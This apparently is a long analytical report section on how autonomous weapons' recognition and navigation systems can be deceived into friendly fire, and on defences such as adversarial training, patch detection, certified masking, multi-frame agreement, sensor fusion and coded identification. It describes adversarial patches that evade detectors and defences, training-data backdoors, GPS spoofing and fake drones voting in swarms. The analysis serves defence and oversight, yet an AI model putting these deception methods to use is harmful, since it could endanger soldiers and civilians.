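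Iran's armed forces said that another American F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, but the country's semi-official Mehr news agency published a conflicting explanation. The full American investigation is still under way, so there is not yet any basis for attributing the loss to an autonomous weapon or to deception.

All three recent incidents followed real attacks. Houthi drones and missiles had threatened the Truman's group, Iran was attacking Kuwait, and Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles near the Strait of Hormuz. Kuwaiti forces had further reason to be on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. Such attacks lead crews to expect hostile objects and give them less time to check what they see.

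The same thing happens without automated identification. Before dawn on 27 February 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired rocket-propelled grenades at two American Bradley fighting vehicles that had become separated from their company. The Bradleys fired back, and American tank crews who saw the shooting thought they were under attack. They got permission to fire and destroyed both Bradleys. The Iraqi attack led to the friendly fire, but the Iraqis had not tried to pass the Bradleys off as Iraqi vehicles.

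An enemy can therefore contribute to friendly fire with an ordinary attack, without knowing anything about the other side's recognition model. This makes friendly fire caused by deception harder to prove, because a confused crew and a recent attack already give an investigator a plausible explanation. To show deception, the investigator would need more specific evidence, such as a recording of a false signal or sensor data showing that a marking changed the label the model gave a target.

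### Drones sent off course

There is clearer evidence of enemies deceiving weapons' navigation systems. Russia's Shahed attack drones have typically flown to coordinates set before launch, navigating partly by satellite signals. Ukraine has used electronic warfare to block or falsify those signals. During 2024, its air force repeatedly reported that Shaheds had turned back towards Russia or flown into Belarus, Russia's ally. Belarus partly corroborated these reports that September, when it acknowledged shooting down drones that had entered its airspace.

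The diversions are better established than their cause. A drone may cross a border because a false signal has misled it, because jamming has left it without a reliable position, or because a part has failed, and its radar track may look much the same in each case. Ukraine's air force also has an interest in crediting its own defences. Its reports of drones crossing the border are evidence that attack drones can end up over friendly territory, but they do not establish that any of them hit Russian or Belarusian forces.

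Simple arithmetic explains how a false position can send a drone the wrong way. The drone steers until the position its receiver reports matches the coordinates of its target. If the reported position differs from the true one by a fixed offset, then

place reached = intended target − offset.

In an invented example, false signals make a drone's receiver report a position 30 kilometres west of the true one, so the drone comes down 30 kilometres east of its target. If its owner's territory lies to the east, the error brings the drone closer to that territory. In practice, the offset may change during the flight, and a drone that also measures its own movement may detect the jump in reported position and ignore the signal.

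A false target causes a different error from diversion. Jarrett's Phalanx aimed accurately at an object its radar had detected, but the object was chaff, not a missile. A diverted Shahed may have nothing on board that identifies objects, so it can reach the wrong place without misidentifying anything. Such a drone does not select its own target, so it is also not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

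The remedies also differ. Better training images might help a recognition model reject a decoy, but they cannot correct a false position. If a false position sends a drone behind its owner's lines, an accurate model only helps it hit its own side.

In the table, only the diverted drones fall under enemy deception, and there is no confirmed friendly-fire loss among them.

| Cause | Case | Mistaken perception | Who or what fired | Evidence of enemy deception |
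|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Patriot and British Tornado, 2003 | Jet taken for an anti-radiation missile | Crew, trusting the system's label | None in the inquiry's findings |
| Accident | Patriot and US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Jet taken for a ballistic missile | Operator, on the system's recommendation | None reported |
| Accident | USS Gettysburg and F/A-18, 2024 | Jet taken for a cruise missile | Captain's decision | None in the published findings |
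| Apparent accident, cause not published | Kuwaiti forces and three F-15Es, 2026 | Unknown | Probably a Kuwaiti pilot | None reported |
| Apparent accident, under investigation | F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | Unknown | Another American aircraft | None reported |
| Friendly decoy | USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991 | Chaff treated as a target | Gun in automatic mode | None; Missouri launched the chaff |
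| Enemy deception, as Ukraine reports it | Shaheds diverted towards Russia and Belarus, 2024 | Drone's own position wrong or missing | No confirmed hit on friendly forces | Ukrainian reports of electronic warfare; Belarus confirmed only that drones had entered its airspace |

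## What happens when many weapons share the same mistake?

None of the wartime incidents involving automated equipment destroyed more than three aircraft. A deceived fleet of autonomous weapons could do far more damage, because an army will usually load the same recognition model into every weapon of a type. Every copy will give the same picture the same label. A marking that makes one copy label a troop carrier hostile will therefore probably work on the others, and a backdoor planted during training will be in all of them.

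Engineers call this common-mode failure. The same fault appears in many units at once because they share a component, which in this case is a model. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where a tsunami in 2011 came over the flood walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. Backup generators are good protection only if they fail separately, but these stood on low ground behind the same walls.

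Scharre thinks people are safer than autonomous weapons in this respect because human mistakes are "idiosyncratic", so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one in the same way. He may overstate the contrast, although two soldiers do differ more than two copies of the same software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

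Separately trained models can also share weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different attacks it takes to defeat most of a group of models. With classifiers of handwritten digits, the number was highest when the models differed in both design and training. Training 20 varied classifiers on labels from a single "teacher" model reduced the number of attacks needed to defeat 85 per cent of the group, although each classifier on its own was about as hard to fool as before. An army that tested its models one at a time would not have detected the change.

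Evidence is mixed on whether a patch that fools one object detector will also fool another. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a patch designed to hide pedestrians from one detector worked 87 per cent of the time on another from the same family, but patches from that family worked only 4 to 30 per cent of the time on a detector of a different design. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches transferred well between these same kinds of design. Both papers tested patches that hide people, and attacks that make a detector give a chosen wrong label usually transfer less well.

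### Damage before correction

Scharre argues that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on its damage potential, which is how much damage it can do before a person corrects it. Damage potential grows with the power of the warhead, the speed of the attacks, the ammunition on board, the area the weapon can reach and the time it takes someone to intervene.

He compares weapons that home in on radar. An operator launches the American HARM missile at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a munition that circles while it looks for a target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, each could destroy only one radar, but the Harpy would be more likely to come across a friendly one, and its owner might be unable to recall other Harpies already in the air. A reusable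 drone with several missiles and the same fault could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each shot, that person could stop the drone after the first mistake.

Scharre writes that an army must also add up the damage that all the weapons of the same type in use could do, since a flaw in one is likely to be in all. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier could therefore still be more dangerous.

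### A hundred munitions

Suppose, with invented figures, that an army launches 100 munitions with the same model and each meets one friendly vehicle. If each munition has a 1 per cent chance of attacking its vehicle, and the errors are independent, the expected number of wrong attacks is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The chance of exactly k wrong attacks is

C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k munitions out of 100. Adding this up for every k from 10 to 100 gives about one in 13 million.

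Now suppose the munitions make no errors of their own, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy has a deception that works on all of them. The expected number is still 0.01 × 100 = 1.

| | Independent errors | One shared deception |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 37 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 13 million | 1 per cent |
| Chance of a hundred | Practically zero | 1 per cent |

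An army that compared only average error rates would see no difference between weapons that fail together and weapons that fail just as often but separately. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about banks and employers that rely on the same model. An applicant wrongly rejected by one gains little by applying to another. The paper therefore measures both how often each model fails and how likely several are to fail together.

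Independent errors also add up when an army uses a weapon in large numbers, but those losses would come over weeks or months, which gives the army time to find the fault. A deception that fools many of the weapons in the same way could cause a hundred wrong attacks in one afternoon.

The example assumes that a wrong label always leads to an attack, that the deception works from every angle, and that nobody halts the launches. It also assumes that the enemy can deceive the munitions about all 100 vehicles, which is the hardest condition to meet. If the deception is a marking and the enemy gets it onto only five carriers, the munitions can wrongly attack only those five. A false navigation signal comes closer to the example because every drone in range that relies on satellites may receive it. A backdoor whose trigger relabels everything in view also comes closer.

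### False reports in a swarm

Weapons that run the same model can make the same mistake even if they don't communicate. If they do communicate, a weapon that an enemy has deceived can also mislead others whose sensors are working properly.

Suppose a swarm attacks a vehicle only if three drones report it as hostile, and each drone has a 2 per cent chance of mislabelling a friendly vehicle. If the errors are independent, all three will be wrong eight times in a million (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02). If two of the drones repeat what the first one reported, the chance is still 2 per cent, because the swarm has counted one piece of evidence three times. Much the same happens if the drones look separately but all run the same model, and a marking on the vehicle deceives it.

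An enemy who controls one drone in a group may be able to invent others. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026) studies a compromised drone that poses as several more by sending false messages to its team. Some of the fake drones report positions that no uncompromised drone can check, and others report positions beside a real drone, so that a check finds something there. The study concerns mapping buildings, but fake drones could presumably also cast the votes that a group of weapons needs to approve an attack.

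An enemy can harm one drone in a swarm by deceiving another. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes an attack that gives one drone a false position. That drone drifts without hitting anything, but its neighbours adjust to its movement and one of them can crash into an obstacle. In an armed swarm, a similar adjustment might push a drone out of its permitted area and over friendly troops.

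A shared picture of the battlefield can spread an error further than a swarm can, because many kinds of weapons and commanders rely on it. Small Wars Journal describes Project Nexus, a British system that combines sensor data from NATO partners into one picture for air operations, and warns that without rigorous testing such systems will carry "encoded failure modes into combat". *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine and Russia already use software that selects targets and directs force. If such software lists a friendly convoy as hostile, weapons with different recognition models may all attack it.

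### Return fire

Suppose an enemy deceives one armed ground robot into shooting at another from the same army. If the second robot is allowed to defend itself, it may shoot back, even though nobody has deceived it. A human pilot did something similar in 2003. The day after an American Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar, but nobody was killed.

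How far the shooting spreads depends on how many further wrong attacks each one provokes. If the average is r, and r is less than 1, a single deception leads to

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

wrong attacks on average. That is 2 attacks if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the shooting may go on until the robots run out of ammunition or targets, or until someone stops them. Two robots that fire only at each other will soon finish. The danger is greater if robots also defend their neighbours, because each shot can then draw in several more.

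Scharre compares fast interactions between machines with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast. In an interview published in December 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said war has no good way to call a timeout. That is true between enemies, but when all the machines belong to one army, that army could build in a pause, provided the order to stop still reaches them.

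### The hurried operator

People who approve each attack can stop a weapon from acting on a wrong label. But if a hundred operators see only the same red symbol, they will tend to make the same mistake, and Scharre's argument about human variety no longer applies. In the example of the 100 munitions, operators who confirmed nine out of ten wrong labels would reduce the losses only from 100 vehicles to 90.

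Haste makes this worse. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) cites Hermanns and Teubner, who found that people under time pressure rely more on rules of thumb and become worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, particularly when the task is complex or the advice unreliable. It also cites an experiment in which AI assistance helped military intelligence analysts make better assessments under time pressure, though the benefit was limited when the information was ambiguous or contradictory, as it would be if a carrier looked friendly but had a hostile label.

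ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which urges the US Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that operators are most inclined to trust autonomy in the conditions where it is most useful. Similarly, critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

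### Withdrawing a weapon that works

In Kwik's story about the patterned turtles, the sentry guns had never before mistaken a villager for a soldier. After the killings, the guns' owner retired all of them, losing a whole class of weapon. Investigators needed weeks to discover that the enemy had made the plastic toys to fool the guns.

Retiring every gun was a reasonable response, because whatever deceived one could deceive the rest. This gives an enemy an easier aim than mass friendly fire, since one convincing incident may be enough to get every gun withdrawn. An enemy might also claim credit for an ordinary accident to make the owner doubt a sound weapon. Withdrawal comes too late for weapons already in the field that no longer obey commands. Scharre compares such a weapon to a mad guard dog, because its owner's troops have to avoid the area even if it attacks nobody.

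Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy has a deception that works on every munition, and that without one each munition errs 1 per cent of the time. If the first munition attacks a friendly vehicle, the chance that the enemy is using such a deception rises to about 50 per cent. If the second does the same, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. On these figures, the owner has good reason to pause after one wrong attack and very strong reason after two.

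### Deception or malfunction?

Two wrong attacks in a row point to a common cause, but that cause may not be an enemy. The calculation left out accidental faults that affect every copy, such as model errors caused by a bad software update or low sun. Experience with self-driving cars suggests that such faults are likely. Cummings (2026) warns in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* that some stay hidden until engineers test the system in the real world.

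The best evidence would be the image the weapon acted on, but it may no longer exist. The philosopher David Danks points out in IEEE Spectrum that some systems process data on the sensor and pass on only the results, so they may not keep the original image. A munition also destroys its memory when it explodes. With swarms, *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) suggests that the "reasoning" of many linked machines may be alien to people, so investigators may have trouble following the decision.

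An army that mistakes a deception for a software bug may repair the wrong thing and send the weapons back out, where the same marking can deceive them again. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may search its vehicles for a marking that isn't there while the faulty weapons stay in service.

### How likely is a mass failure?

A hundred munitions approach from different sides and heights, so their sensors rarely record the same image, and a pattern that deceives one may fail on the next. This reduces the danger less than one might expect. If the enemy has a deception that works on only 20 of the 100 munitions on average, it will still almost always cause ten or more wrong attacks, so the overall chance of that many stays close to 1 per cent. If it works on only five on average, the chance falls to about 1 in 3,500, which is still thousands of times higher than with independent errors.

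Short missions and small numbers help more. A missile that searches for a few seconds near a known target will seldom meet a friendly vehicle, and an army that launches five single-use munitions can make at most five wrong attacks. Large swarms are also still rare. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a researcher who judged that no swarm in use by September 2025 had hundreds of drones moving together on their own, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls swarming "not yet a fully mature class of technology". The rarity of large swarms limits the spread of false reports between weapons, but not common-mode failure, which requires only that many weapons carry the same model. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use the same company's autonomous drone.

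The strongest protection is a person who notices the first error and can act on it. After the Tornado was lost, the US Army put its Patriot batteries on standby. Scharre credits the operators with preventing a mass fratricide, although a Patriot still shot down an American jet little more than a week later. An army that launches its 100 munitions in groups of ten, and checks the results each time, would lose ten vehicles to a shared deception instead of a hundred. But it has to see the results, and the operators at Bakhmut had no video. The check must also be quick. On USS Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire, which is longer than the flight of a HARM.

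## Can the recognition system be made harder to deceive?

An operator who halts a fleet after its first wrong attack has still lost a vehicle. To prevent that attack, the owner has to make the recognition system harder to deceive. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, and most of them help against an enemy who doesn't know about them. But nearly all the tests measure whether a detector still finds an object despite a pattern meant to hide it, or whether a classifier avoids wrong labels of any kind. An army can't tell from either result how often its drone would label a friendly carrier as hostile.

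### Training on attacked examples

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial patterns to the training pictures and keep the correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore the patterns. In an early example, RAND's radar experiment, small reflectors on the vehicles cut the detector's score from 57 to 32, and retraining on pictures with reflectors brought it back to 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an enemy can use such an attack only once if the owner discovers it, because a software update may take only hours. How soon the owner discovers the attack depends on luck and on how often someone checks.

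The retrained detector only had to handle a reflector that had been included in its training. To prepare a model for patterns nobody has used yet, developers compute new ones throughout training. This method, called adversarial training, usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 such models with normally trained models of the same or a similar design. On average, their accuracy on ordinary pictures was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the benchmark. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they correctly labelled 73 per cent of ordinary pictures and 47 per cent of attacked ones. These models were classifiers, and the attacks made slight changes across whole image files. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that adversarial training has also lowered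 the accuracy of object detectors.

Lower accuracy can cause friendly fire. Suppose, with invented figures, that the training cuts the share of marked friendly vehicles that the system labels hostile from 60 to 20 per cent, but raises the share for unmarked ones from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. If q is the share of friendly vehicles the enemy has marked, the training prevents 0.4 × q errors per vehicle and adds 0.002 × (1 − q). These are equal when q is about 0.005, so the training reduces friendly fire only if the enemy has marked more than about one friendly vehicle in 200. Since crews guard their vehicles, the enemy may never mark that many.

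*ARMOR* describes a method for aerial cameras that takes less computation. Its developers trained a detector on pictures of cars with the background blacked out and patches of random colours on the cars, so they did not have to compute attack patterns. The detector's confidence that a car was present averaged 0.92 on ordinary pictures. It fell to 0.62 when the attacker knew the defence and designed a patch against it, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for rival defences. The strongest attack lowered the detector's confidence to 0.48, just under the 0.5 that a detector usually needs to report a car. With printed patches on real cars, the new detector averaged 0.75 and a conventionally trained one 0.38.

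The method made the detector less confident when motion blurred the pictures. On fast-moving toy cars without a patch, its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the conventional detector. More importantly for friendly fire, the training restores the detector's ability to find a car, which doesn't help a friendly crew if the detector then mistakes their vehicle for an enemy one.

### Finding and covering the pattern

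Developers can also add a program that searches each picture for adversarial patches and covers them before the model runs, without changing the model itself. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such programs on patches that hide people. Without a defence, 11 detectors averaged 31 out of 100 on a standard measure of how well they found the people. The best three programs each raised this to about 76. One of them, PAD, took about 30 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for a drone in flight, but the highest scorer, NutNet, was also among the fastest.

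The programs did worse with patches that looked like natural images. The best of them recovered only 10 to 13 points, compared with 36 to 43 for cruder patches. This is partly because the natural-looking patches did less harm, so the detectors still scored above 70 with no defence.

An enemy who knows which program the owner uses can design a patch that the program overlooks. Zheng and colleagues found that such patches substantially bypassed the existing defences, although programs with complex or random steps were harder to bypass. In *SpaNN* (2025), a patch designed to escape one program also escaped rival programs, two of which did much worse than their developers had reported. *DisPatch* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a method that removes the patch with an image generator. The detector still scored above 84 out of 100 against attackers who knew about the method. But the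 method's developers devised those attacks themselves, and the *SpaNN* result is a reason to wait for independent tests.

Covering patches could also put friendly vehicles at risk. In photographs of printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them. A coloured panel that marks a vehicle as friendly is also an unusual patch on its surface, so a program might cover it and remove the vehicle's protection.

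It would be safer for the weapon to hold fire when it detects a possible patch. This would reduce attacks on friends, but it would also spare more enemies, because the enemy could protect its own tanks by putting obvious patches on them. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a drone over mixed traffic but not for a gun defending a trench.

### Defences with a guarantee

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the result. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers parts of the picture with overlapping masks, one at a time, and has the model label each masked version. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. If all the labels agree, the patch cannot have decided the label, because the model gave the same one with the patch hidden. If they disagree, a counting rule picks the label.

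The number of masks needed along each side of a picture is L / (M − w), rounded up, where L is the width of the picture, M the width of a mask and w the width of the patch, all in pixels. A 224-pixel picture with an 88-pixel mask and a 32-pixel patch needs 224 / 56 = 4 masks along each side, or 16 in all, so the model has to run 16 times instead of once. An earlier method, PatchCleanser, applied masks in pairs, which would take up to about 16 × 16 = 256 runs. Lyu and colleagues use a single round, though with extra masks so that several cover each spot. Their method also raised the share of pictures with a guaranteed correct label by up to 13.4 percentage points.

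Guarantees are harder to give for a picture that an enemy has already altered, which is the case a weapon would face. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave them for 35.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide, while the best earlier method gave them for none.

A weapon that can hold fire may not need the correct label. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) worked on a guarantee that the system raises an alarm whenever a patch has caused a wrong label. For preventing friendly fire, this is more useful than a guarantee that the label is correct.

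The proofs rest on assumptions that an enemy can break. *CertMask* allows for one rectangular patch of known size, so an enemy would use two, or paint the whole vehicle. Zheng and colleagues tested two guaranteed defences for detectors. On one detector, with a single patch, the better of the two scored 69, while the best defence without a guarantee scored 87. The better guaranteed defence also needed exponentially more computation as the number of patches rose. At long range, a carrier may be only 30 pixels wide, so an 88-pixel mask that hides the patch also hides the carrier and leaves the model nothing to label.

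### Several scales and several models

RAND's printed patches failed above 30 metres because the camera could no longer resolve them. To use this as a defence, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system's owner enlarge and shrink each picture, run a model suited to each size, and compare the results. They think one pattern is extremely unlikely to deceive the models at every size, and a disagreement between the results could prompt a person to check the picture. They based this recommendation on their drone footage but did not test it.

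An enemy who knew about this defence would compute a pattern that works at a range of sizes, just as the turtle's pattern was computed for a range of distances, and would probably need a larger or more conspicuous one. Shrinking a picture also removes fine detail, including whatever distinguishes a friendly carrier from a hostile one, so the system may be able to identify the vehicle in the smallest version only as an "armoured vehicle".

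The RAND team tested a secret form of preprocessing, in which the owner shuffles the pixels before the model receives them. It made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's accuracy by 20 per cent. A drone would also have to carry the secret on board, so an enemy who captured the drone could find the secret.

Requiring two different models to agree is more promising, because it is hard for an attacker to make both give the same chosen wrong label. In 2016 experiments by Liu and Chen's team, a pattern computed against one model produced the chosen label in another for at most 4 per cent of pictures, while a pattern computed against four models did so in a further model for up to 46 per cent. If a marking makes the first model label a friendly carrier hostile on 60 per cent of passes, and the second model makes the same error in 4 per cent of those cases, both are wrong on 2.4 per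 cent of passes. At 46 per cent, both are wrong on about 28 per cent. Chosen errors transfer between models better now than in 2016, so the higher figure is probably the safer guide. Requiring agreement also means missing more real targets. If each model recognises 90 per cent of hostile tanks and their misses are independent, both recognise only 81 per cent.

The models have to differ substantially from one another. In the *ARMOR* tests, a patch computed against a freely available base model cut the confidence of several defended models built on that base model from above 0.9 to between 0.31 and 0.48. The confidence of a much smaller detector with a newer design fell less, from 0.66 to 0.55, although that detector was weaker to begin with.

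Training each model on different pictures would add variety, but pictures of military vehicles are scarce. RAND tried this for another purpose, to have spare models in case an enemy stole the one in use. A model trained on all the pictures was still right 18 per cent of the time when attacked by someone without access to it. Three models each trained on a third of the pictures were right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time under the same kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend spares only where theft is likely.

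### Keeping faults out of the training data

Splitting the training pictures among several models may be more useful against backdoors. Suppose an enemy has corrupted one supplier's pictures, and the owner trains only one of three models on them. When the trigger appears, the other two models outvote the faulty one. This fails if the enemy has corrupted pictures from several suppliers, or if all three models started from the same corrupted base model.

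An owner can also try to keep corrupted pictures out of the training data. Developers can record who supplied and labelled each picture, lock the files so that they can detect later changes, and have a second person check a sample. If an enemy has corrupted 100 of 100,000 pictures, a random sample of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999^1000), and a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. But the checker also has to recognise the corrupted picture, which is hard with a clean-label backdoor. Even a complete record of where a picture came from doesn't prove that its supplier was honest.

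Masking can help after training, because the argument behind it doesn't depend on why the model reacts to a patch. If a picture contains a small trigger and every masked version gets the same label, the trigger did not decide that label. An enemy could respond with a large trigger or several copies of a small one.

There is little evidence on how well any of this would protect a weapon. In February 2026, Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a warning from DARPA officials that nobody had a way to assess military AI already in use for such vulnerabilities. DARPA had just awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million under the SABER programme to develop a way to do so.

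### How many frames must agree?

A drone's camera takes many pictures of the same vehicle, so the weapon can wait to attack until several of them produce the same label. If it acts on single frames at 30 frames a second, a marking that produces a hostile label in only 1 per cent of them will trigger an attack after 1 / (0.01 × 30) = 3.3 seconds on average. RAND's calculation about hiding uses the same arithmetic.

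The remedy is to require n hostile labels in a row. If each frame is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the average wait until n wrong frames in a row is

(1 − p^n) / ((1 − p) × p^n) frames.

| Hostile labels needed in a row | Average wait if the marking works in 1 per cent of frames | Average wait if it works in 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 2 | 5.6 minutes | 0.15 seconds |
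| 3 | 9.4 hours | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 | About 100 billion years | 14 seconds |
| 30 | Practically never | 4.4 days |

On these figures, requiring frames to agree for one second would defeat even a strong marking. But the figures are based on the assumption, which RAND also made, that errors in different frames are unrelated, and a painted marking that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

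Suppose the marking still works in 1 per cent of frames overall, but after one wrong frame the next is wrong 95 per cent of the time. The chance that a given ten frames in a row are all wrong is then 0.01 × 0.95^9, or about 0.6 per cent, compared with one in 10^20 if errors were independent. Waiting for ten frames therefore gives the owner little more evidence than a single frame. The chance is still about 0.2 per cent with 30 frames, and it takes 90 frames, or three seconds, to reach 0.01 per cent.

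The weapon should therefore count how many different views give the same label, rather than how many frames do. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches from 3 to 9 metres away, the patches became less effective with distance, and the defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on. A drone that flies straight at a vehicle may stay within the angles at which a marking works, but one that must get the same label from two sides is more likely to leave them. An enemy can respond with a pattern that works from many sides. The turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different angles, so if five such views were independent, all five would be wrong 37 per cent of the time (0.82^5).

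Requiring every frame to agree can also stop the weapon from attacking real enemy tanks. If the model labels a hostile tank correctly in 90 per cent of frames, and errors are independent between frames, it labels ten in a row correctly only 35 per cent of the time. Requiring eight correct labels out of ten raises this to 93 per cent, and a random error that occurs in 1 per cent of frames would still almost never occur in eight out of ten. Getting a second view from another side takes longer, because the drone has to fly there while the target moves or shoots.

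### Adding other sensors

Sensor fusion means combining evidence from different kinds of sensor before deciding what an object is. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, distinguishes two main forms. In early fusion, one model receives the combined data from all the sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own model, and the software compares their results. Either should help against a pattern printed on a vehicle, because the pattern doesn't change the vehicle's radar echo. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues expected that using several sensors would defeat most adversarial patterns.

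Tests published since then are less reassuring. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five systems that combine a camera with radar. Strong blur in the camera picture cut the scores of the two object detectors among them by about a quarter, while deleting 70 per cent of the radar points cut them by less than 3 per cent. Such detectors commonly look for objects in the camera picture first and then keep only the radar points that match, so the radar could do little to correct the camera's errors. Blur is cruder than a computed pattern, and the researchers were not trying to make the detectors report a chosen label. Still, an army that adds radar to a drone should check whether the radar data can override the camera's.

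Enemies can also try to deceive several sensors at once. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 3D-printed object that fooled a camera and a laser scanner in 2021, and a 2024 study of a single object designed to deceive a camera, a laser scanner and radar together. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) notes that fooling several sensors is harder than fooling one, but that disturbing one sensor can disrupt the combined result.

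*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes a simulated attack that inserted matching false evidence into camera and laser data. The detector reported a car or pedestrian that wasn't there in 85.5 per cent of 400 scenes. This high rate is unsurprising because the false objects came from recordings of real ones, so the detector was responding correctly to the data it received. Producing such signals outdoors at the right moment is harder and remains untested.

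Sensors can also fail together without an enemy deceiving them. RAND's case study on fusion is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, and two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software also relabeled her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, each time discarding the record of where she had been. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system should keep a record of each object and match every new detection to that record, whatever the object's current label.

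### When only the vehicle's side is in doubt

Sensor fusion works best against deception about what an object is. An inflatable tank has no hot engine, and a lorry with a pattern on its roof still has a lorry's radar echo. But a friendly troop carrier is an armoured vehicle, so radar, heat camera and laser scanner will all correctly identify it as one without showing which side it belongs to.

Bayes' rule shows why this agreement is no help. After a new sensor reading,

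odds that the vehicle is hostile = previous odds × P(reading if hostile) / P(reading if friendly).

If both armies drive the same type of carrier, the radar reading is equally likely whether the carrier is friendly or hostile. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the reading doesn't change the odds that the carrier is hostile. The same is true of the heat camera and the laser scanner, so ten such sensors would provide no more information about the carrier's side than one.

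Fusion can make the attack more likely even when the added sensors are correct. Suppose a marking deceives the farmland drone's camera, and the model assigns a confidence of 0.7 to "hostile armoured vehicle", 0.1 to "friendly armoured vehicle" and 0.2 to "farm machine". The drone attacks only above 0.8, so it does not attack the carrier. If radar and a heat camera then correctly rule out the farm machine, its confidence is divided proportionally between the other two labels. "Hostile armoured vehicle" rises to 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, and the drone attacks. To avoid this, designers could set separate thresholds for the vehicle's type and its side, and count only evidence about its side towards the second.

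When the two armies use different vehicles, radar and heat signatures can help show which side a vehicle belongs to. RAND's radar detector learned to identify ten types of military vehicle, although it was far from reliable even before the attack. This evidence is weaker when the armies share designs or use captured vehicles, as in Ukraine, where both sides have T-72s.

The running record that RAND recommends might help more. If a drone has followed a carrier since the carrier left friendly positions, it has evidence of the carrier's side that no single picture contains and that paint cannot change. It has no such record if it arrives when the carrier is already halfway across the strip.

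## Can friendly forces identify themselves to the weapon?

Radar and heat cameras can't show which side a troop carrier is on, but its crew can identify it by transmitting a coded signal, reporting their position, or fixing a marking to the roof. Engineers call this cooperative identification because it works only if the friendly force takes part.

A valid reply indicates that a vehicle is friendly, but a vehicle that does not reply is not necessarily an enemy. Its radio may be broken, its code may be out of date, or nearby jamming may be blocking the signal.

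### Challenge and coded reply

Air forces have needed such signals since radar began to detect aircraft too far away to recognise. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the first attempts. In 1937, British engineers ran a wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and switched it on and off, so that each aircraft's radar echo grew and shrank in a known pattern. This worked for one aircraft, but the patterns of a group would have overlapped. Two years later, the US Navy put rotating rods on a destroyer for the same purpose, but an enemy could easily have copied them.

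Designers then turned to the transponder, a radio that transmits when it receives a query. In today's systems, an interrogator sends a coded query towards an object that the radar has found. The transponder on board decodes the query and replies only if the code is right. It sends its coded reply in all directions, and the interrogator uses the direction of its own beam to match the reply to the object.

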